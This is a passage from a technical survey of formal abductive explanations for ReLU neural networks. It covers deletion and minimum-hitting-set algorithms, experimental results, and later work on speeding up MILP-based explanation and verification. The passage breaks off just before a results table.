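For the input p = q = r = 1, the three-feature classifier has two abductive explanations, r = 1 alone and the pair p = 1, q = 1. Both are minimal because neither contains a redundant value, but only the first is a smallest explanation. Finding a minimal explanation is much easier than finding a smallest one.

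### The deletion algorithm

The first algorithm starts with all the feature values fixed and tries to remove them one at a time:

1. Take a feature that has not had its turn and free it, so that it can take any value in its range.
2. Ask the solver whether the network's constraints, the values still fixed and the negated prediction have a solution.
3. If the query is infeasible, the other values still entail the prediction, so leave the feature free permanently.
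4. If the query has a solution, fix the feature at its original value again.
5. Stop when every feature has had one turn.

A second pass would remove nothing more, even though the algorithm tests the early features while most of the others are still fixed. Suppose feature j could be dropped from the final set without losing the entailment. When the algorithm tested j, the fixed values included at least everything in the final set. Adding premises never destroys an entailment, so those fixed values without j would also have entailed the prediction, and the algorithm would have dropped j. Dropping several values at once can't work either. If the remaining values entailed the prediction, putting back all but one of the dropped values would preserve the entailment, so that one value could be dropped alone, which was just ruled out.

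The argument assumes that the solver answers every query. If a query times out, the safe choice is to keep the feature. The resulting set still entails the prediction, but it may contain redundant values.

The algorithm makes one query per feature, and *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) notes that each query is an NP-complete problem. Consecutive queries differ only in which inputs are fixed, so a program can keep the same model loaded and change a few constraints. Ignatiev and colleagues give this as their reason for using general-purpose solvers instead of the faster specialised verifiers available at the time.

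The deletion algorithm can start from a set of features selected by LIME or another heuristic instead of the full input. One query checks whether the values of those features entail the prediction. If they do, the algorithm removes any redundant features from the set.

### How the order of the features matters

On the two-input network, the algorithm returns the explanation x₁ = 0.7 whichever input it tests first. If it starts with x₁, it keeps x₁ and then drops x₂, and the two queries worked by hand cover both steps. If it starts with x₂, it drops x₂ and then needs one new query, with both inputs free. The solver can return the tie at x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0.2, so x₁ = 0.7 has to stay.

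Ignatiev and colleagues give an example in which the order of the tests matters. A model takes two integers, i₁ and i₂, and returns 2 if both are 0 or less and 1 otherwise. For the input i₁ = 3, i₂ = 2 it returns 1, and either value alone entails that prediction. If the algorithm tests i₁ first, it drops i₁ because i₂ = 2 still entails the prediction. It must then keep i₂, because with both integers free the model could return 2, so the explanation is i₂ = 2. Testing i₂ first gives i₁ = 3 instead.

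Whatever order the features are checked in, every explanation must include a feature if changing it alone can change the prediction. Otherwise, the values of the other features entail the prediction, so at least one explanation leaves that feature out. Testing each feature this way also takes n queries. The test shows that x₁ belongs to every explanation in the two-input network and that neither feature does in the integer example.

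### Finding a smallest explanation

The second algorithm starts with no values fixed. It picks a small set of values and uses the solver to check whether they entail the prediction. If they don't, the solver returns a counterexample, which agrees with the input on the chosen values but differs on some other features. Every explanation has to fix at least one of the features that differ, because otherwise the counterexample would match the explanation and still get a different prediction.

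The algorithm records the differing features as a group. Its next proposal is a smallest set that contains at least one feature from every recorded group, known as a minimum hitting set. For the three-feature classifier and the input p = q = r = 1, a run could go as follows:

| Query | Proposed values | Counterexample (p, q, r) | Group recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | (0, 0, 0) | p, q, r |
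| 2 | p = 1 | (1, 0, 0) | q, r |
| 3 | q = 1 | (0, 1, 0) | p, r |
| 4 | r = 1 | none exists | |

The fourth proposal entails the prediction, so the algorithm returns r = 1. No explanation is smaller, because every explanation contains a feature from each recorded group and this proposal is a smallest set that does so. The algorithm never repeats a failed proposal, because each counterexample adds a group that has no feature in common with the proposal that failed. If the deletion algorithm had tested r first, it would have returned the longer explanation, p = 1 and q = 1.

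The second algorithm, however, may need exponentially many queries. An explanation with at most k values exists if fixing some k features at their given values keeps the prediction the same for all values of the other features. Confirming even a correct guess of those features requires solving a full entailment query. Ignatiev and colleagues cite earlier proofs that the corresponding problem for propositional formulas is hard for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. This class contains NP, and most researchers believe it is strictly larger.

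The recorded groups are also useful as contrastive explanations. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that, when freed together, allows the prediction to change. In the example, the contrastive explanations are {p, r} and {q, r}. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* restates a 2020 result that the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa. Here the minimal hitting sets are {r} and {p, q}, the two explanations found earlier.

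### The experiments

Ignatiev and colleagues tested both algorithms on 12 tabular datasets with 9 to 32 features and 164 to 691 samples each. For each dataset, they trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 neurons and encoded it in Fischetti and Jo's form. They used CPLEX as the MILP solver and Yices2, the best of four SMT solvers in preliminary tests, as the SMT solver. Each solver had 30 minutes per dataset to explain all the samples.

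The table gives averages per explanation for the deletion algorithm on seven of the datasets.

| Dataset | Features | Features kept | CPLEX (seconds) | Yices2 (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| australian | 14 | 8.79 | 0.33 | 1.38 |
| backache | 32 | 19.28 | 0.85 | 5.08 |
| cleve | 13 | 8.62 | 0.32 | 3.32 |
| cleveland | 13 | 9.23 | 0.34 | did not finish |
| hepatitis | 19 | 11.42 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
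| heart-statlog | 13 | 8.13 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| voting | 16 | 4.56 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

CPLEX was faster on average on 10 of the 12 datasets. Yices2 was faster on heart-statlog and voting, so the paper slightly overstates its result when it says that MILP "consistently outperforms" SMT. CPLEX's running time was also more predictable. Its slowest explanation on any dataset took 2.75 seconds, while Yices2 took over a minute for one sample in cleve.

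The deletion algorithm kept 60.5% of the features on average, with dataset averages ranging from 28.5% on voting to 86.7% on glass, which is not in the table. The share could vary even more within a dataset. In australian, some samples needed only one feature and others needed all 14.

CPLEX finished computing smallest explanations for only nine datasets. On those nine, the explanations kept an average of 52.6% of the features, compared with about 58.2% for the deletion algorithm, a difference of less than six percentage points. Smallest explanations also took longer to compute. On hepatitis, the average explanation shrank from 11.42 features to 9.39, but the average time rose from 0.06 seconds to 2.89. Ignatiev and colleagues call the overall advantage of smallest explanations "questionable".

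They also trained networks with 15 or 20 hidden neurons to tell two MNIST digits apart, such as 1 and 3. Each image has 784 pixels, so an explanation took 784 queries. CPLEX needed 52.86 seconds per explanation on average, or about 0.07 seconds per query. Yices2 and the other SMT solvers didn't produce any explanations within an hour, and no solver found a smallest one in that time. The minimal explanations kept 63.92% of the pixels on average, or about 500.

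The method still works well on networks of this size. In the 2026 paper, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva used Gurobi on networks with hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons, trained on 21 datasets with 7 to 60 features. Gurobi finished all 3,755 abductive explanations, taking an average of 0.24 seconds each. The explanations contained a mean of 19.7 features and a median of 15. The queries tested whether a rival class could be ahead by at least 0.0001, so the proofs don't rule out a win by less than that.

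### What the explanation is about

An abductive explanation describes a trained model, which may not have learned anything true about the world. Ignatiev and colleagues trained four networks on the voting dataset, which contains 16 votes by each member of the US House of Representatives. They then explained why each network classified the same member as a Republican. The four explanations all differed, and each contained between three and five votes.

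An earlier method explained a Bayesian network classifier's prediction for the same member, and its smallest explanations contained nine votes. Ignatiev and colleagues suggest that neural networks may generalise better. The comparison can't establish that or show that their explanation method is better, because the two methods explained different classifiers.

### Inputs that never occur

The guarantee covers every combination of values in the features' ranges. If 500 pixels are enough to fix the prediction for an image of a 3, the other 284 can take any shades of grey without changing it, including patterns that no scanned digit would contain. This makes the guarantee strong but also lengthens the explanation, because a feature has to stay even if only an unrealistic combination of values for the omitted features would change the prediction.

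*Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) responds by adding background knowledge to the premises. In their example, a model predicts whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. For one person, the only explanation consists of education, marital status, occupation and relationship. But everyone in the dataset whose relationship is "husband" is also married. With the rule "if husband then married" among the premises, marital status becomes redundant and the other three features are enough.

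Such a rule is easy to add to a MILP. If the binary variables h and m stand for "husband" and "married", the rule is h ≤ m. Every old explanation still entails the prediction, but it may now contain redundant values, which the deletion algorithm can remove.

The input has to satisfy the rules. If a record lists an unmarried husband, the premises contradict each other, and the algorithm could return "husband and unmarried" as an explanation of any prediction. Even a rule that fits all the training data may have exceptions among new inputs, and the guarantee doesn't cover them. Yu and colleagues report which rules each explanation relies on so that a person can judge whether those rules are reasonable. They tested the approach on decision lists, boosted trees and binarized neural networks, but not on ReLU networks.

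The main difficulty is finding the constraints on the features. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) says that these are unknown in most cases, so someone has to infer them from data. That is plausible for a table with columns such as "relationship", but much harder for pixels.

Constraints can also create duplicate explanations. If the rules make "husband" equivalent to "married and male", two explanations that differ only in this wording apply to the same people. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) proposes definitions that keep only one of several explanations with the same coverage.

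### Explanations restricted to a neighbourhood

Another way to exclude strange inputs is to let the free features move only a limited distance from their original values. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) defines such distance-restricted explanations and treats the unrestricted kind as a special case. Each query is then a robustness query with some inputs fixed, so tools built for robustness can answer it. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses this connection to compute explanations for a residual network on CIFAR-10, although these explanations may include redundant pixels.

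The explanation now depends on the distance. For the two-input network at (0.7, 0.2), let each free feature change by at most ε, within its usual range:

| ε | Abductive explanations of class 1 |
|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | The empty set |
| From 0.25 to just below 0.5 | x₁ = 0.7, or x₂ = 0.2 |
| 0.5 or more | x₁ = 0.7 |

When ε is below 0.25, the network predicts class 1 for all allowed values of both inputs, so the prediction is robust and no value has to stay fixed. At ε = 0.3, fixing x₂ = 0.2 is enough, because x₁ can't fall below 0.4. At ε = 0.5, x₁ can fall to 0.2, which produces a tie. Someone who reads "x₂ = 0.2 explains the prediction" without knowing ε could easily believe something false about the network. An empty explanation, though correct, doesn't show which feature would matter if the input changed more.

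### Too many features to read

Even without strange inputs, an explanation with 500 pixels or 20 table columns is hard for a person to use. Searching for the smallest explanation helps little, because it removed only a few features on the 2019 datasets.

Contrastive explanations are usually much shorter, with an average of 2.1 features and a median of one in the 2026 experiments on ReLU networks. A contrastive explanation identifies features that could change the prediction if they took suitable values, but not the features that guarantee the current prediction. When Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva added the features that must stay fixed to guarantee the new prediction, the average total rose to 22.6.

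*On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) weakens the guarantee instead. The kept values only have to give the same prediction for a large enough share of the inputs that match them. This allows shorter explanations, but the condition is no longer entailment, and a single feasibility query can't check it because one counterexample doesn't refute a claim about, for example, 95% of inputs. The share also depends on how likely each input is, which brings back the problem of unrealistic inputs.

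For images, the kind of unit used in an explanation may matter more than the number of units. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) replaces pixels with features that the network computes internally, and argues that these correspond better to concepts people use. This helps only if people can recognise the concepts. The method is designed for networks that classify by comparing parts of an image with learned prototypes.

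### Explanations that follow the chosen order

The MNIST images show most clearly how the order of testing affects an explanation. Ignatiev and colleagues first tested the pixels from the top left corner to the bottom right. The algorithm dropped the top of the image while most of the pixels below were still fixed, then kept the bottom. They admit that the result is logically correct but gives no reasonable hint about why the network chose that digit.

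They then tried removing the pixels furthest from the centre first, and in another run the dark pixels first. The explanations moved towards the centre in the first case and towards the light strokes of the digit in the second. These explanations look more sensible, but mostly because the researchers chose which pixels to try removing first. Someone who sees only the result could mistake the preference for central pixels for a property of the network. Boumazouza and colleagues describe the problem as circular, because choosing a good order requires knowing which features are important, which is what the explanation is supposed to reveal.

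One response is to compute many explanations and combine them. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) describes formal feature attribution, which scores each feature's importance using all the abductive explanations or a sample of them. In the integer example, each feature appears in one of the two explanations, so both features would get the same score, whichever order the algorithm used.

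Computing all the explanations is often impossible, though. Take a classifier that returns the majority of 21 yes-or-no features, and an input in which all 21 are "yes". Any 11 of them form a minimal explanation, so there are 352,716 explanations. A sample may be enough for rough scores, but the sampling method can bias the scores towards some features, much as a fixed order does.

### Ranges instead of exact values

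An explanation such as x₁ = 0.7 applies only to inputs with exactly that value, so for continuous features it may never apply to another real case. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) replaces each value with a set of values, as large as possible, for which the prediction is still guaranteed. Its algorithm widens a range in steps and checks the entailment after each one. Short steps require many queries, but if the steps are long, the range can end well short of its true limit.

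The optimisation method of Rocha Filho and colleagues avoids these steps because it finds each end of a range with a single solver call. Their first version, Onestep, widens the features one after another, each as far as possible, which can leave almost no room for the later ones. Their second version, Twostep, first widens each range only part of the way, for example by a quarter of the available distance, and then extends the ranges as far as possible in a second pass.

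One of their examples is a positive diabetes prediction for a person with a glucose level of 194 and a body mass index of 35.9. Both versions need only these two of the eight features:

| | Glucose | Body mass index |
|---|---|---|
| Onestep | 188.96 to 199 | 35.66 to 67.10 |
| Twostep | 190.56 to 199 | 34.45 to 67.10 |

The Twostep rule covers a narrower glucose range but allows a lower body mass index. Both rules are correct, and neither contains the other, so a person still has to choose between them.

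Rocha Filho and colleagues also counted how many records in each dataset satisfied an explanation. For ReLU networks on a blood donation dataset with four features and 748 records, the average was about 150 with Onestep and up to 162 with Twostep. On a glass dataset with nine features, the average was 1.5 with Onestep and up to 2.5 with Twostep. On the five datasets with 13 to 34 features, neither version averaged more than 1.07 records, including the record being explained.

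Each of these five datasets has at most 569 records, so a narrow box in 13 or more dimensions would contain few of them. When Rocha Filho and colleagues generated artificial records close to the originals, Twostep did cover more of them than Onestep in many cases. But an explanation of one patient's result would rarely fit another patient.

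## Making explanation checks faster, 2024–2026

The deletion algorithm makes one query per feature, so explaining a single MNIST image takes 784 queries, each of which can be slow on a deep network. A group at the Instituto Federal do Ceará in Brazil has published three studies on reducing this time. Carvalho and colleagues change the constraints that describe each neuron, Gomes and colleagues run a fast test before calling the solver, and Queiroz and colleagues divide each query into smaller ones. All three methods use CPLEX and still guarantee that the explanation entails the prediction and contains no redundant feature.

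### Changing the encoding

Carvalho and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 20 neurons on 12 tabular datasets. They encoded each network in both Fischetti–Jo and big-M form, then explained every record. They separately timed how long it took to build the constraints, including the solver calls that find each neuron's bounds.

The big-M form was faster to build on 11 of the 12 datasets. The largest reduction was 18%, on heart-statlog, where building took 3.06 seconds instead of 3.76. The Fischetti–Jo form was faster at computing explanations on seven datasets, the big-M form was faster on three, and they tied on two. Most differences were small compared with the variation between records.

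The big-M form saves little time, even though it has 40 fewer continuous variables and 40 fewer constraints for a network of this size. The extra variables in the indicator form are the slacks s, which presolve can substitute away because the equation x = y − s determines each of them once x and y are known. Both forms have the same binary variables, and if the solver converts the indicator constraints using the same bounds, the two relaxations allow exactly the same inputs and outputs. Branch and bound then has the same choices to make in either form. The only remaining saving comes from solving smaller linear programs, and a program with around a hundred variables takes very little time anyway.

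The reported improvement of up to 16% in total time shrinks as a user explains more records. It matches the time for one build plus one average explanation on heart-statlog, 3.47 seconds against 4.17. But a user builds the constraints only once, however many records they explain. After 100 explanations at 0.41 seconds each, the saving is below 2%.

On the voting dataset, using the big-M form made explaining predictions 8% to 41% faster for networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 100 neurons, but no faster for networks with two hidden layers.

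### Trying intervals before the solver

Gomes and colleagues add a step before each query that uses interval arithmetic to compute a range for every neuron, given the exact values of the features that are still fixed and the full ranges of the others. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the feature under test is unnecessary and the solver doesn't need to run.

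If the algorithm tests x₂ first in the two-input network at (0.7, 0.2), it fixes x₁ = 0.7. As in the query worked by hand, this puts o₁ in [1.1, 1.7] and o₂ in [0.4, 1.0]. These ranges don't overlap, so the algorithm drops x₂ without calling the solver.

If it frees x₁ instead, the ranges overlap and the solver has to decide, but the intervals still help. The second neuron's lower bound rises from −0.5 to −0.2, which shrinks the largest error in its relaxation from 0.25 to about 0.14. In other cases, the new bounds show that a neuron is stable, so its binary variable can be removed. On the deepest network for Digits, a dataset of 64-pixel images, this removed 67% of the binary variables, up from 6%.

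The test is stricter than necessary. For the input (0.6, 0.2) with x₂ free, the intervals give o₁ ≥ 0.9 and o₂ ≤ 1.0, so the method would call the solver. But o₁ − o₂ = 2y₂, and y₂ is at least 0.1, so o₁ always exceeds o₂ by at least 0.2 and the prediction stays class 1. Subtracting the two output formulas before computing the interval would have answered the query with very little computation.

The table gives the total time in seconds to explain a fixed sample of records for seven of the 14 networks.

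| Dataset | Network | Solver only | Intervals first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 6 layers of 8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Sonar | 6 layers of 8 | 16.5 | 31.8 |
| Sonar | 8 layers of 12 | 160.8 | 58.5 |
| Digits | 3 layers of 8 | 186.6 | 189.1 |
| Digits | 6 layers of 12 | 3,505 | 376 |
| MNIST | 4 layers of 8 | 1,456 | 2,444 |
| MNIST | 6 layers of 8 | 9,171 | 2,513 |

The best result was the 89% reduction on Digits, but the method was slower on eight of the 14 networks, including all those for Iris and Wine, the two smallest datasets. The method computes intervals and rewrites constraints at every check, and the time this takes is worthwhile only if the queries would otherwise be slow.

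### The missing time on MNIST

For the six-layer MNIST network, Gomes and colleagues report that solver time fell from 9,152 seconds to 0.13 seconds. The total time was still 2,513 seconds, far more than the solver time explains. They say that the additional steps add "minimal overhead" and don't break down the remaining time.

The experiment covered 20 images, or 15,680 checks, so the remaining time was about 0.16 seconds per check. In the original method, everything outside the solver took only 19 seconds, or about 0.001 seconds per check.

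Among the other MNIST networks, going from four layers of 8 neurons to six layers multiplied the original solver time by more than six but raised the new method's total time by only 3%. Widening the four layers from 8 neurons to 10 raised the new method's total by 19%. Nearly all the weights in these networks connect the 784 pixels to the first layer, so adding two layers adds few weights, while adding two neurons per layer increases the number of weights by about a quarter. The remaining time therefore seems to depend on the number of weights and not on how hard the search is.

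The most likely cause is Python code that processes weights or constraints one at a time. With an ordinary array library, interval arithmetic on a network this small should take well under a millisecond. If this explanation is right, a better implementation could remove most of the 2,513 seconds, and the method is more promising than it appears from its published total.

The reported solver time of 0.13 seconds is hard to believe. Overlapping intervals never prove that a feature is necessary, so every pixel that stays in an explanation must have gone through the solver. Even if each explanation kept only 50 pixels, there would have been 1,000 solver calls at 0.13 milliseconds each, while the original method averaged 0.58 seconds per call on the same network. The reported time is also the same for all three MNIST networks and between 0.56 and 0.58 seconds for all four Digits networks, although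 the networks differ in size. A timer that recorded only one call per image could produce this pattern.

The 2,513 seconds therefore probably include some solver time. The total times are safer to compare, and they give a speedup of 3.6 times on this network and 9.3 times on the deepest Digits network.

### Cutting a feature's range in half

Queiroz and colleagues split the query in two without changing the algorithm. Suppose the premises allow a feature x to take any value from l to u, and let m be the midpoint. The premises entail the prediction if and only if they entail it both when x ≤ m is added and when x ≥ m is added.

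If the original premises entail the prediction, so do both halves, because adding a premise never destroys an entailment. Conversely, if both halves entail the prediction, so do the original premises. Any assignment that satisfies the original premises has a value of x that is at most m or at least m, so it satisfies all the premises of at least one half, and the prediction therefore holds for it.

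The proof works for any split point m, not just the midpoint, and it holds even though both parts include m. Repeating the argument for a second feature gives four parts, and applying it to k features gives 2ᵏ parts.

In the two-input network with x₂ = 0.2, the solver can split the range of x₁ at 0.35. In the upper half, the second neuron's input is between 0.15 and 0.5, so the neuron is stable and class 1 always wins. In the lower half, its input is between −0.2 and 0.15, so it still needs its binary variable, and the solver can return the tie at x₁ = 0.1 as a counterexample. A counterexample in either half refutes the whole claim, so a solver that starts with the lower half can skip the upper one.

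Slicing branches on an input instead of a binary variable. A general-purpose solver could get a similar effect by branching on the ReLUs, but slicing lets the user recompute every neuron's bounds for each part before the search begins. However, it requires more solver calls, and some of them are useless. If the sliced feature is still fixed at its original value, normally only one half contains that value. The other half's premises contradict each other, so its query is infeasible regardless of the prediction.

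Queiroz and colleagues chose up to three features at random to slice, which gives at most eight parts. Their networks had two, three or four hidden layers of 16 neurons. The table shows the total time, in seconds, to explain each test set.

| Dataset | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 4 layers, three features sliced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 32 | 150 | 6,156 | 3,867 |
| Heart-Statlog | 10 | 70 | 3,318 | 1,974 |
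| Hepatitis | 4 | 16 | 463 | 626 |
| Auto | 13 | 56 | 387 | 460 |
| Glass | 6 | 39 | 218 | 171 |

In networks with four layers, slicing cut the running time by 37% on Australian and 40% on Heart-Statlog but increased it on Auto and Hepatitis. In networks with two layers, slicing increased the running time on all five datasets.

Queiroz and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to removing binary variables. This explanation fits the Australian dataset, where slicing three features raised the share of binary variables removed from 1% to 23%. It fits Heart-Statlog less well, because the saving there was larger even though the share rose only from 3% to 5%. Narrower bounds also tighten the relaxations of neurons that remain unstable, which may account for some of the difference.

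Chance may account for some of it too. On the three-layer Auto network, slicing removed no binary variables, yet the time was 56 seconds without slicing, 49 with one sliced feature, 69 with two and 51 with three. MILP solvers often take a quite different path through the search after a small change to the model. The experiments used only one random choice of features per network, so it is hard to separate the effect of slicing from chance.

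### How the cost grows with depth

The unsliced times in the same table show why these studies use such small networks. On the Australian dataset, adding a third layer made explanations about five times slower, and adding a fourth made them another 41 times slower. The test set is a tenth of the dataset's 690 records, so an average explanation took about half a second with two layers and a minute and a half with four. At one query for each of the 14 features, the four-layer network took more than six seconds per query, though it has only 64 neurons.

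Each additional layer adds 16 binary variables, which multiplies the number of on/off combinations by 65,536. The solver is far from that worst case, but solving still gets harder with each layer. Depth is a particular problem because each layer's relaxation starts from the relaxed values of the layer before, so the errors build up and the solver must fix more binary variables before it can close a branch. Stable neurons help little, because they allowed at most 3% of the binary variables to be removed from any of the 15 networks before slicing.

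Adding a fourth layer multiplied the time by 48 on Heart-Statlog but by only six or seven on Glass and Auto. Each figure comes from a single trained network, so none is a reliable growth rate.

Using intervals first seems to slow this growth. When the networks for Digits grew from four to six layers of 12 neurons, Gomes and colleagues' original times rose from 623 to 3,505 seconds, while the times with intervals rose only from 287 to 376. Combining the two methods is an obvious next step, because halving a feature's range also narrows the intervals. But their separate savings can't simply be multiplied, because the second method would have fewer slow queries left to speed up.

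### Explanations from specialised verifiers

Other groups replaced the general-purpose solver with verifiers built for neural networks and handled far larger models. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* first looks for an explanation on a smaller version of the network and enlarges it when necessary. The smaller network is built so that any set of features sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original. With a verifier called CORA, this method reduced computation time by 41% on MNIST, 36% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs.

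Boumazouza and colleagues' method, FAME, frees several pixels at once instead of testing them one at a time. Passing individual tests does not guarantee that pixels can be freed together. In the earlier example with two integers, the model's prediction survives freeing either one but not both. FAME uses bound propagation to compute a budget for each rival class, which is the amount by which the rival's score is certain to be below the predicted class's score at the original image. It also computes each pixel's maximum contribution to closing that gap. A set of pixels can be freed together if its total contribution stays within every budget. In one of their examples, three features contribute 2, 7 and 3 against a budget of 10, so any two can be freed but not all three.

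Finding the largest such set is itself a MILP, with a binary variable for each pixel. Boumazouza and colleagues tried this, but a simple rule that takes the pixel with the smallest penalty first was 9 to 12 times faster in a single round and freed at most about nine fewer pixels on average.

After freeing a set of pixels, FAME recomputes the bounds for a region in which only a limited number of further pixels may change, then repeats the process. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 residual network, one round freed an average of 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels, while repeated rounds freed 476, in about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre GPU. VeriX+, an earlier method that relies on an exact verifier, timed out or ran out of memory on this network.

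The remaining 548 pixels are sufficient, but some may be redundant, because FAME keeps any pixel that it can't prove irrelevant using its bounds. On smaller networks, running VeriX+ afterwards removes the redundant ones. The combination gave smaller explanations than VeriX+ alone on three of four networks, for example 114 pixels instead of 160 on a convolutional MNIST network. On the fourth, a traffic-sign network, the explanations were larger, at 333 pixels instead of 313, so the paper's claim of consistent improvements in size is too strong.

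*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) covers the largest networks and also changes how timeouts are handled. When a query times out, the feature is usually kept fixed, which is safe but makes later counterexamples harder to find. The new method labels the feature "unknown" and lets it vary in later queries. The result separates pixels for which the verifier found a counterexample from pixels it couldn't settle. Fixing both groups still guarantees the prediction.

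On a convolutional MNIST network with 230,000 ReLUs, the usual rule took almost four hours per image, kept 452 pixels, and found no counterexamples. The new rule took 74 minutes and kept 457 pixels, finding counterexamples for 207 of them. These averages cover only three images. Whether a kept pixel has a counterexample or is classed as unknown also depends on the order in which pixels are tested, so a pixel with a counterexample isn't necessarily more important than an unknown one.

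Much of the speedup on smaller networks came from finding counterexamples faster. When the algorithm frees one more feature, De Palma and colleagues start an attack from the most promising input of the previous search and vary only the new feature. On a traffic-sign network with 100 ReLUs, adding this attack cut the average time from 275 seconds to 55. The attack would complement the intervals in Gomes and colleagues' method well because it can settle features that the algorithm keeps, and intervals can settle only those it drops. The solver would then be needed only for the queries that neither could resolve.

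The next table compares the largest or slowest cases. The first two times are averages calculated from the published totals.

| Study | Network | Range of the free features | Time per explanation | Redundant features possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queiroz and colleagues | 64 ReLUs, 14 features | Full | 56 seconds, with slicing | No |
| Gomes and colleagues | 6 layers of 8, MNIST | Full | 126 seconds | No |
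| Boumazouza and colleagues | 7-layer residual network, CIFAR-10 | Within 2/255 | 32 minutes | Yes |
| De Palma and colleagues | 230,000 ReLUs, MNIST | Within 0.25 | 74 minutes | Yes |

Better software explains only part of the huge difference in size. The two larger studies let pixel values change only by a limited amount, which leaves many more neurons stable than the full range does. Each study also used a robustly trained network, ran its method on GPUs, and gave up the guarantee of minimality. A bank that wants to know whether income matters at all for a loan decision needs a result that covers the full range of incomes, not only small changes.

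*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) extracts bounds on each neuron from the specialised verifier α,β-CROWN, which it describes as the state of the art, and uses them to explain neural additive models. These models add up the outputs of separate small networks, each of which takes only some of the features as input.

These methods still use MILP. On their smallest networks, with 20 ReLUs, De Palma and colleagues call Gurobi before any branching if quick bounds fail to prove the claim. On harder networks, they call it only after branching has fixed every unstable neuron, when no choices between cases remain.

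## Mixed-integer solvers inside current verifiers

The verifiers that handle the largest networks no longer give a MILP solver the whole query, but several still use one for part of it. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) describes one such verifier, Hybrid MILP. It first runs α,β-CROWN, the leading specialised verifier, for 10 or 30 seconds. If that doesn't settle the query for an image, it calls Gurobi many times on simplified versions of the query, each with binary variables for only a few neurons.

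### Binary variables for a few neurons

Partial MILP uses binary variables for only some of the unstable neurons, whereas a full MILP encoding uses them for all and an LP relaxation for none. The verifier "opens" a neuron by requiring its variable a to be 0 or 1. For the other unstable neurons, a can take any value from 0 to 1, so their outputs can lie anywhere in the triangle around the ReLU.

As with the LP relaxation, an infeasible result proves the claim, but a solution may not be a real counterexample because the relaxed neurons can have outputs that the network never produces.

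The earlier one-input network shows both outcomes. Its hidden neurons are h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), its output is o = h₁ − h₂ − x, and the claim is o ≤ 0.25 for x between −1 and 1. If the verifier opens only the first neuron, o can't exceed 0, so the query is infeasible and the claim is proved even though the second neuron is still relaxed. If it opens only the second, the solver can return x = 0 with h₁ = 0.5, which makes o = 0.5. Running the real network at x = 0 gives 0, which shows that the counterexample is spurious, but the claim stays undecided until the verifier opens the first neuron too.

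Hybrid MILP works through the network layer by layer. Gurobi minimises and maximises each neuron's input sum, with a few earlier neurons encoded exactly. The premises entail each resulting bound, so the verifier can add it to the premises for the next layer. Tighter bounds shrink the triangle relaxations in that layer and may make some of its neurons stable.

With K neurons open, a call has at most 2ᴷ on/off combinations to consider, and the number of calls grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. Liao and colleagues measured the trade-off for the third layer of an MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons:

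| Neurons opened | Seconds | Average width of the bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 | 1.76 |
| 10 | 22.5 | 1.37 |
| 20 | 42.1 | 1.15 |
| 25 | 139.9 | 1.06 |
| 29 | 373.1 | 1.00 |
| All 116 | 3,300 | 0.90 |

Opening 20 neurons achieves about 71% of the possible improvement in just over 1% of the time. Hybrid MILP opens 21 to 24 neurons for this layer and fewer for deeper hidden layers, where each call involves a larger model.

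### Choosing the neurons

An earlier partial MILP method by Huang and colleagues considers only the layer immediately before the target neuron. It scores each candidate neuron by the absolute value of its weight times the width of its bounds. In the one-input network, both hidden neurons get a score of 2, although only the first is worth opening.

Liao and colleagues first solve the LP relaxation with no neurons open. They then estimate how much the bound would improve if a neuron's output were corrected to the true ReLU value. When maximising, the score for a neuron in the layer just before the target is:

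weight × (output in the LP solution − ReLU of its sum in the LP solution)

The LP solution for the one-input network is x = 0, h₁ = 0.5 and h₂ = 0. The first neuron's score is 1 × (0.5 − 0) = 0.5 and the second's is −1 × (0 − 0) = 0. Opening the first neuron lowers the maximum by 0.5, which matches its score.

The correction for a neuron two layers back has to pass through the neurons in between. If one of these has a positive weight to the target, its output in the LP solution lies on the upper edge of its triangle, so the method multiplies the correction by that edge's slope, u/(u − l). If the weight is negative, the output lies on the ReLU itself, so the correction passes through in full while the neuron is on and has no effect while it stays off. Scores borrowed from branch-and-bound verifiers use the slope in both cases, because they are computed without an LP solution that would show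 which case applies.

Liao and colleagues prove that their score never underestimates the benefit of opening a neuron on its own, but the score can be too high. Suppose the output of the one-input network were h₁ − h₂ − 0.5x. The LP would reach its maximum of 0.5 at every x from 0 to 1. If the solver returned x = 0, the first neuron would again score 0.5, but opening it would gain nothing, because the real network outputs 0.5 at x = 1. A neuron that scores zero may still become useful once others are open.

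In a test on one CIFAR-10 image, opening 10 neurons chosen by this score gave bounds as tight as opening 22 chosen by the score borrowed from branch and bound. Opening four chosen by this score gave bounds as tight as opening 24 chosen by Huang and colleagues' method. Liao and colleagues report a similar pattern on other images but show detailed results for only one of them.

The scores are much less useful for choosing the branching order. With the same 45 neurons open, Gurobi took 252 seconds using its own order and 448 seconds using the order of the scores. The scores come from a single LP solution, and that solution changes from branch to branch.

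### Results on hard networks

Liao and colleagues tested the first 100 images on each of seven networks. They describe the first six as "verification-agnostic", meaning they were not trained to be easy to verify. The seventh, a residual network, was trained to be easy to verify and has 107,496 ReLUs, the same number as the network Tjeng and colleagues verified. The table shows the share of images for which each verifier found neither a proof nor a counterexample, with the average time per image in brackets.

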